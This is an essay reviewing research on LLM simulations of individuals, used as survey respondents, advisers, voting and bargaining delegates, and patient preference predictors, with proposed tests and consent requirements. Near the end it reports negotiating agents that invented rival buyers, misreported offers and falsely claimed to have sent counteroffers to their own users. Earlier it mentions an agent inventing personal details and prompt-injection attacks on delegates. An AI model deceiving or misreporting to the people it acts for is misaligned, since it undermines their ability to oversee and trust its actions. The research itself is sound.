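*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, from September 2026, tested whether simulations could compensate if each of 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 had recruited just 10 percent fewer participants. That requires a correlation of about 0.32 between simulated and real responses within each experimental group. The correlation has to be calculated within groups because a simulation that predicts only the treatment's average effect gives no information about which participants differ from their group's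 average. The highest correlation was 0.26, which would save at most 6.7 percent of participants. In 500 random draws per experiment, the simulations never fully compensated for the missing participants.

Reproducing an effect was a poor guide to savings. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the standardized effect was 0.76 for participants and 0.94 for their simulations, but the correlation between participants' answers and their simulations' answers within groups was 0.003. Shuffling the simulated answers among the people in each group would not have changed the effect. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the simulated effect was in the wrong direction.

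The same paper also tested a more favorable case, in which Democrats and Republicans guessed how negatively the other party sees them. The best of six models could have reduced the variance by 6.9 percent if researchers had known the ideal λ. When they had to estimate λ from a small human sample, adding the simulations often made the result less precise. The human answers removed most of the bias. With 500 of them, GPT-4.1-mini's average deviation from the human results fell from 46.6 to 3.5 points, but with that many human answers, the corrected figure depends mostly on those answers.

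Simulations can help more when a researcher has very few respondents. Bang and colleagues, who had models estimate the answers of whole populations, define a model's worth as the number of randomly chosen people whose average answers would be equally accurate. Their sixteen models were worth 6 to 23 people on older surveys and 7 to 49 on new polls. With the right weighting, adding a model worth 23 people to a sample of n people gives the accuracy of a sample of n + 23. This doubles the effective size of a sample of 23 but adds only about 2 percent to a sample of 1,000. A model's worth is also an average over many questions, and half of the best model's squared error came from the worst tenth of them. Unlike prediction-powered inference, this method has no human check on the particular questions the model gets wrong.

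Adding more models hardly helps. All sixteen together were only as informative as 25 people on the older surveys, because they made largely the same mistakes. Giving a model real answers to other questions in the same survey helped more. On weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 went from the equivalent of 31 people to 39 when Bang and colleagues put three such results in its prompt, and to 51 when they put in half the survey. A researcher who can pay for either a second model or a few more interviews is better off with the interviews.

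Companies such as Simile and Aaru sell simulated respondents. A customer who wants to know how many interviews these could replace should ask for the per-question correlation on questions like their own, measured on people whose answers the company did not use. One who only wants to find confusing questions before a real survey needs much less evidence, because the survey itself will expose most mistakes.

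### Advice and rehearsal with the person present

An adviser can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, as long as the person it simulates is there to disagree. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with decisions about resuscitation. In workshops run by a team in Singapore, fifteen adults trained an agent based on GPT-4o to represent them. They went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to a final illness with weeks to live and relatives who disagree. The agent's decisions matched theirs in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 percent).

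The score is weak evidence of how well such an agent would do on its own. Participants entered their preferences at the start of every round, so the agent never had to go far beyond its source data. The scenarios also got steadily grimmer, and a fixed rule that accepts resuscitation in the first two and refuses it in the last three might have matched many people's choices. But participants could see what the agent chose and argue with it. Some mainly wanted it to help them work out their own wishes, and others wanted an advocate that could defend those wishes to relatives. Some could imagine it deciding for them, but one version of that role still required a human to approve its decisions.

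Disagreement between an agent and the person it represents can be useful. If the agent predicts that Denise would refuse resuscitation and the answer surprises her, either the agent is wrong or she hasn't settled the question, and she can find out which. But she may also adopt a confident, plausible answer simply because she saw it first. She could avoid this by writing down her own choice before looking at the agent's.

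Rehearsal has a further problem when the simulation represents somebody else. Denise might practice asking for a raise with a simulation of her boss, built from his emails, and this could help her find her words. But simulations often err toward agreeableness, so an easy rehearsal is no reason to expect an easy meeting. Her boss also isn't there to correct the simulation if it agrees to something he would refuse.

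People seem to prefer advice to delegation. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 participants played bargaining games with an AI advisor, a coach or a delegate that acted on its own. They strongly preferred the advisor, although groups earned the most in total with the delegate. Participants often changed or ignored the suggestions because they wanted to stay within cautious social norms. The paper counts this as a loss of welfare, which is right if they care only about money. But if Denise would rather make a neighbor a modest offer than a more profitable one, overriding the advice makes the offer reflect her own preference.

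### Delegates that vote, bargain and reply

A delegate acts before the person has seen the decision. Personal agents are already on the market, and Meta has launched one called Muse. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) compare such agents with brokers and elected officials, who also act for others on incomplete information. Most of these agents follow instructions and don't imitate anybody. But when the instructions don't cover a case, the agent has to guess what its user would want, and that guess relies on some simulation of the user, however thin.

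Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied AI delegates that might vote on individual policies for citizens, so that citizens would not have to choose between two candidates' whole programs. The data came from 267 Brazilians who chose between pairs of proposals during the 2022 election. The researchers fine-tuned six older models on data from half of the participants and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7 percent of the time and most of the others about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

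The models usually did better than a rule that always picks the proposal from the candidate on the voter's side, and they could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate. Picking whichever proposal most other participants preferred would be a harder baseline to beat. The delegates were less personal than the term "digital twin" suggests, because each was given only its voter's demographic traits and political orientation. Delegates for two people who filled in the form the same way would have cast identical votes. All six models were more accurate for left-wing participants than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without, so an election run through them would have represented those groups better.

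The same models were useful for estimating the group's overall preferences. When real choices were available from only 5 percent of the participants, adding predicted choices raised the R² with the full group's preferences from about 30 percent to about 75 percent. A city could use such a tool to learn which proposals are popular long before it would be fair to let the tool vote for anyone.

Token holders of the NEAR blockchain vote on how to run it. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* scheduled an AI delegate for early 2026 that would vote on token holders' behalf. The first version was to apply general criteria for judging proposals, and each user would be able to personalize a later version. One participant in the discussion of the roadmap welcomed the project but thought it too early to give an agent much voting power.

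It also isn't obvious that a voting agent should copy its user. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes a representative that votes as the person would from one that votes for the person's best interests, even against their present wishes. Every measure of fidelity counts a vote against those wishes as an error. To Denise, an agent that overrules her in her own interest looks the same as one that has misunderstood her, so a builder should at least tell her whether the agent is meant to follow her wishes or her interests.

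The most realistic trial of agents that bargain for people is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded the employees' belongings for a week without consulting them. In the market where people actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Most participants were satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

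One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had apparently inferred his taste correctly without knowing what he owned. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, mentioned moving into a new home and other details it had made up. A stronger model got better prices than a weaker one. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 in a market where the stronger model represented the seller and $38 in one where the weaker model did. Yet people gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale), so their satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent served them well.

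Anthropic did not run a market where people bargained for themselves, so the trial can't show whether the agents traded as their users would have. Personal instructions made little difference to the results. Some employees asked for tough bargaining and others for kindness to colleagues, but the tough agents did not get significantly better deals after Anthropic accounted for asking prices. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared models with people and found that the models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while the people made concessions out of fairness. Total gains could still look similar, so a builder who checks only the totals would miss the difference.

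### Why a good average does not license action

Suppose Denise's agent makes the choice she would have made in 98 of 100 sales, and the two it gets wrong are a box of old magazines and her father's tools. The 98 percent figure counts those mistakes equally, though the one about the tools probably matters far more to her. The worst mistakes also tend to be rare, which makes them hard to find in a test. Even if an agent gets 300 test decisions right in a row, its error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

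People's circumstances change. An agent built from last year's interview with someone may keep buying parts for a truck that person no longer drives. More source data about the old situation won't help, and existing simulations tend not to update people's views even when given information about new conditions.

Simulations also repeat their errors, whereas in a survey one person's random error partly cancels another's. If Denise's agent is off by $2 in a random direction on each of 500 purchases, the total error will typically be around $45, but if it always concedes $2 too much, she loses $1,000. Simulations are more like the second case, because a consistent model such as Claude Opus 5.5 repeats its wrong answers.

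When many people use the same model, they share its errors. If a delegate leans slightly toward one side on a tax, the votes of 10,000 people who use it will lean the same way, which can change the result even though no single voter would notice much. A second model is a weak safeguard. When the best model in the study by Bang and colleagues missed a population's answer by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time. Gudiño-Rosero also examined attacks in which someone hides instructions in the text these systems read. An attacker who finds wording that works on one delegate can use it on all the others.

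### Patients who cannot answer

When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors often ask a surrogate, usually a relative, what the patient would have wanted. Surrogates get this wrong in about a third of cases, according to research that Sim and colleagues cite, and many find the responsibility very hard to bear. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on a patient's own data to predict their wishes. An older proposal was to predict those wishes from the preferences of people with similar traits.

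Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* reported in October 2025 that no hospital had deployed such a system, though a researcher at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle was taking first steps toward a pilot. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the proposal's supporters say they have not yet finished a detailed prototype.

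The nearest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used conventional machine learning on survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants. Its models predicted whether someone would want resuscitation with up to 70.6 percent accuracy, and even the model that used only demographic data was more accurate than the participants' own partners. This is encouraging for prediction in general, but it is little evidence that AI can simulate a particular patient.

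Earp and colleagues also cite the first interview study by Park and colleagues as evidence, describing it as predicting people's attitudes with about 85 percent accuracy. That figure is normalized, and the study's questions were close in subject to its interviews. Someone's old messages may contain nothing about ventilators, and simulations do poorly on subjects missing from their source data.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's records contain real evidence of their wishes, the family can read it directly and in context, and if they don't, the model will produce something plausible from what it knows about people in general. A model might still help a little, because it may combine many faint clues that no relative would notice. But in the interview study, simulations gained only a little on questions that the transcripts didn't clearly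 help to answer, which is a weak basis for a decision about resuscitation. A tool that finds the relevant passages and shows them to the family would keep most of the benefit without inventing statements for the patient.

No one can check the prediction with a patient who has lost capacity. Illness may change even patients who recover, so their later answers don't show what they would have said before. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictions on healthy people with hypothetical scenarios, and where possible on people shortly before they lose capacity. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to foresee, so even a perfect simulation of someone as they were last year could be wrong about what they want now.

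The data may be unfair. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often say less about the preferences of marginalized patients. Black and Hispanic patients are also less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. If there is no order, a model can't determine from the record whether the patient wanted resuscitation or never discussed it.

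In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported tools that predict which treatment a patient would want, but they wanted to make the decision themselves. Some worried that hospitals would use the predictions to refuse expensive care.

The most promising suggestion, which Earp and colleagues attribute to Ballantyne and Style, is to have the model draft an advance directive, a document stating someone's wishes for future care, while the person can still read and change it. Denise could then strike out anything wrong. The model would save her some work, and the document that doctors later read would contain her decisions.

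### The dead

A simulation of a dead person has the same problems permanently, because its source data can no longer grow and nobody can run the decisive test of comparing its answers with new ones from the person. Schwitzgebel and colleagues could compare their model with Daniel Dennett because he answered the same ten questions. He died in 2024, so a newer model of him could be checked only against what he had already written, which its training text very likely contains.

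An archive that finds and quotes what Denise said about the house is different from a simulation that tells her daughter to sell it. The daughter can judge the quotation herself. The simulated advice may be only the default assistant's opinion in Denise's voice, and her daughter is less likely to notice this while grieving. If Denise agreed to the archive, her heirs shouldn't assume that she also agreed to the simulation. They may also have a stake in what the simulation says, particularly about a will.

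### Tests before an agent acts

Researchers have tried most of the tests a builder needs, though not together on one agent. The table lists the tests with the closest attempts at each.

| Test | What the builder does | Closest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole subjects held out | Removes everything about a subject from the source data, then asks about it | Li and colleagues, on three policies |
| Item mean | Checks whether the average human answer does as well | Ahn and colleagues; Park and colleagues with the most common answer |
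| Swapped predictions | Scores each person against somebody else's simulation | Ahn and colleagues; Li and colleagues swapped interviews |
| Retest | Asks the person the same questions again some weeks later | Park and colleagues; Toubia and colleagues |
| Real choices | Compares the simulation with what the person does when it costs something | Park and colleagues, with bonuses of up to $10 |
| Long sessions | Repeats test questions at intervals in a long conversation | Luz de Araujo and colleagues, with fictional characters only |
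| Abstention | Asks about matters on which the source data is silent and checks whether the agent declines | Partly: Park and colleagues tested stated probabilities on survey questions |

A builder needs to compare the agent with the item mean and also run the swap, because an agent can use real information about Denise and still do worse than the average answer, as the simulations in the 19 studies did. An email or a purchase has no item mean, so the builder can instead have a generic assistant do the same task, show Denise both results unlabeled, and ask which is closer to what she would have done.

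Abstention matters most for a delegate and has the least evidence behind it. The agent needs a rule for when to ask. If p is the probability that its choice matches Denise's, it should act alone only if

p > 1 − (cost of asking her ÷ cost of a mistake)

If the attention a question takes is worth $1 to the person and returning a wrong part costs $50, the agent needs to be 98 percent sure to act without asking. For a mistake that costs $10,000, the threshold is 99.99 percent. A builder would need about 30,000 test decisions without an error to support that figure, so in practice the agent has to ask. The rule also depends on the agent's probabilities being well calibrated. Park and colleagues found that they were on the General Social Survey, but a builder can't assume the same for subjects the source data omits, where calibration matters most.

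After these tests, the agent should spend some weeks making decisions that are not carried out. Denise handles her affairs as usual without seeing the agent's choices, and the builder compares her decisions with the agent's, weighting each disagreement by the harm the agent's choice would have done. She can then hand over one kind of decision at a time. The agent might qualify to reorder brake pads within a month but never to reply to her sister. The builder should repeat the comparison whenever the underlying model or Denise's circumstances change, because earlier results are weak evidence of how the agent will do after the change. Project Deal went straight from a short interview to real trades, and Anthropic notes that it does not consider this a model for real deployments.

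### Confirmation and consent

There is a strong case for letting an agent prepare decisions and having the person confirm them. Reading a draft takes less effort than writing one, and the person can correct a mistake before the agent acts on it. The corrections also record Denise's own choices on the exact kind of task the agent performs, which the source data lacks.

A user's involvement can also improve the results. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent had only a written description of its user's preferences. In others, it could consult the user, who also had to approve the final deal. Agents earned 13.7 percent more for the user's side, on average, when the user was present. The gain was about half as large when the user only talked with the agent at the start, and there was no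 gain when the user sent only neutral phrases such as "I'll leave it to you".

The best objection to relying on confirmation comes from the same experiment. With a user present, the agents misbehaved toward the other side about twice as often, for instance by inventing rival buyers. In 14.3 percent of the games, they also misled or pressured their own user. One reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, and another claimed to have sent a counteroffer that it never sent. Models played the users and judged the behavior, so the rates may differ with real people. But the simulated users could not see the negotiation, and neither can a person who approves a deal based only on the agent's summary. Denise should see the actual offer and the messages that led to it.

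After approving fifty good drafts, a person may approve the next one without reading it. In Project Deal, the people who got worse prices did not notice, even when asked to rate their deals. A builder could occasionally insert a wrong draft, with the person's agreement, to check whether they still catch errors. It also makes sense for the agent to ask less often about trivial matters, so that the person takes its requests for approval seriously.

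A person has to consent to each specific use of an agent that simulates her. Giving a two-hour interview for a study doesn't mean she has agreed to let a company negotiate in her name, and letting an agent order parts doesn't mean she has agreed to let it vote. She should also be able to withdraw her consent, which is fairly simple when the agent works from a description of her in a prompt and harder once a builder has trained her character into a model's weights.

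Training an agent on a person's messages also affects the people who wrote to them. The archive behind the simulation in *Who are you?* included messages that other people had written to the man it imitated. Denise's archive would also include messages from other people, so an agent trained on it could repeat what her sister told her in confidence.

People also need to know whether they are dealing with a person or her agent. A supplier might accept a promise from Denise that he wouldn't accept from software, and a friend might tell her things meant only for her. Estonia is working on part of this problem with a plan to give AI agents official digital identities. According to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), the plan extends the country's existing system for delegated authority to agents that act for a user, without making them legal persons. A supplier could then check that an agent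 has Denise's permission to order parts, but not whether she would have wanted the ones it ordered.
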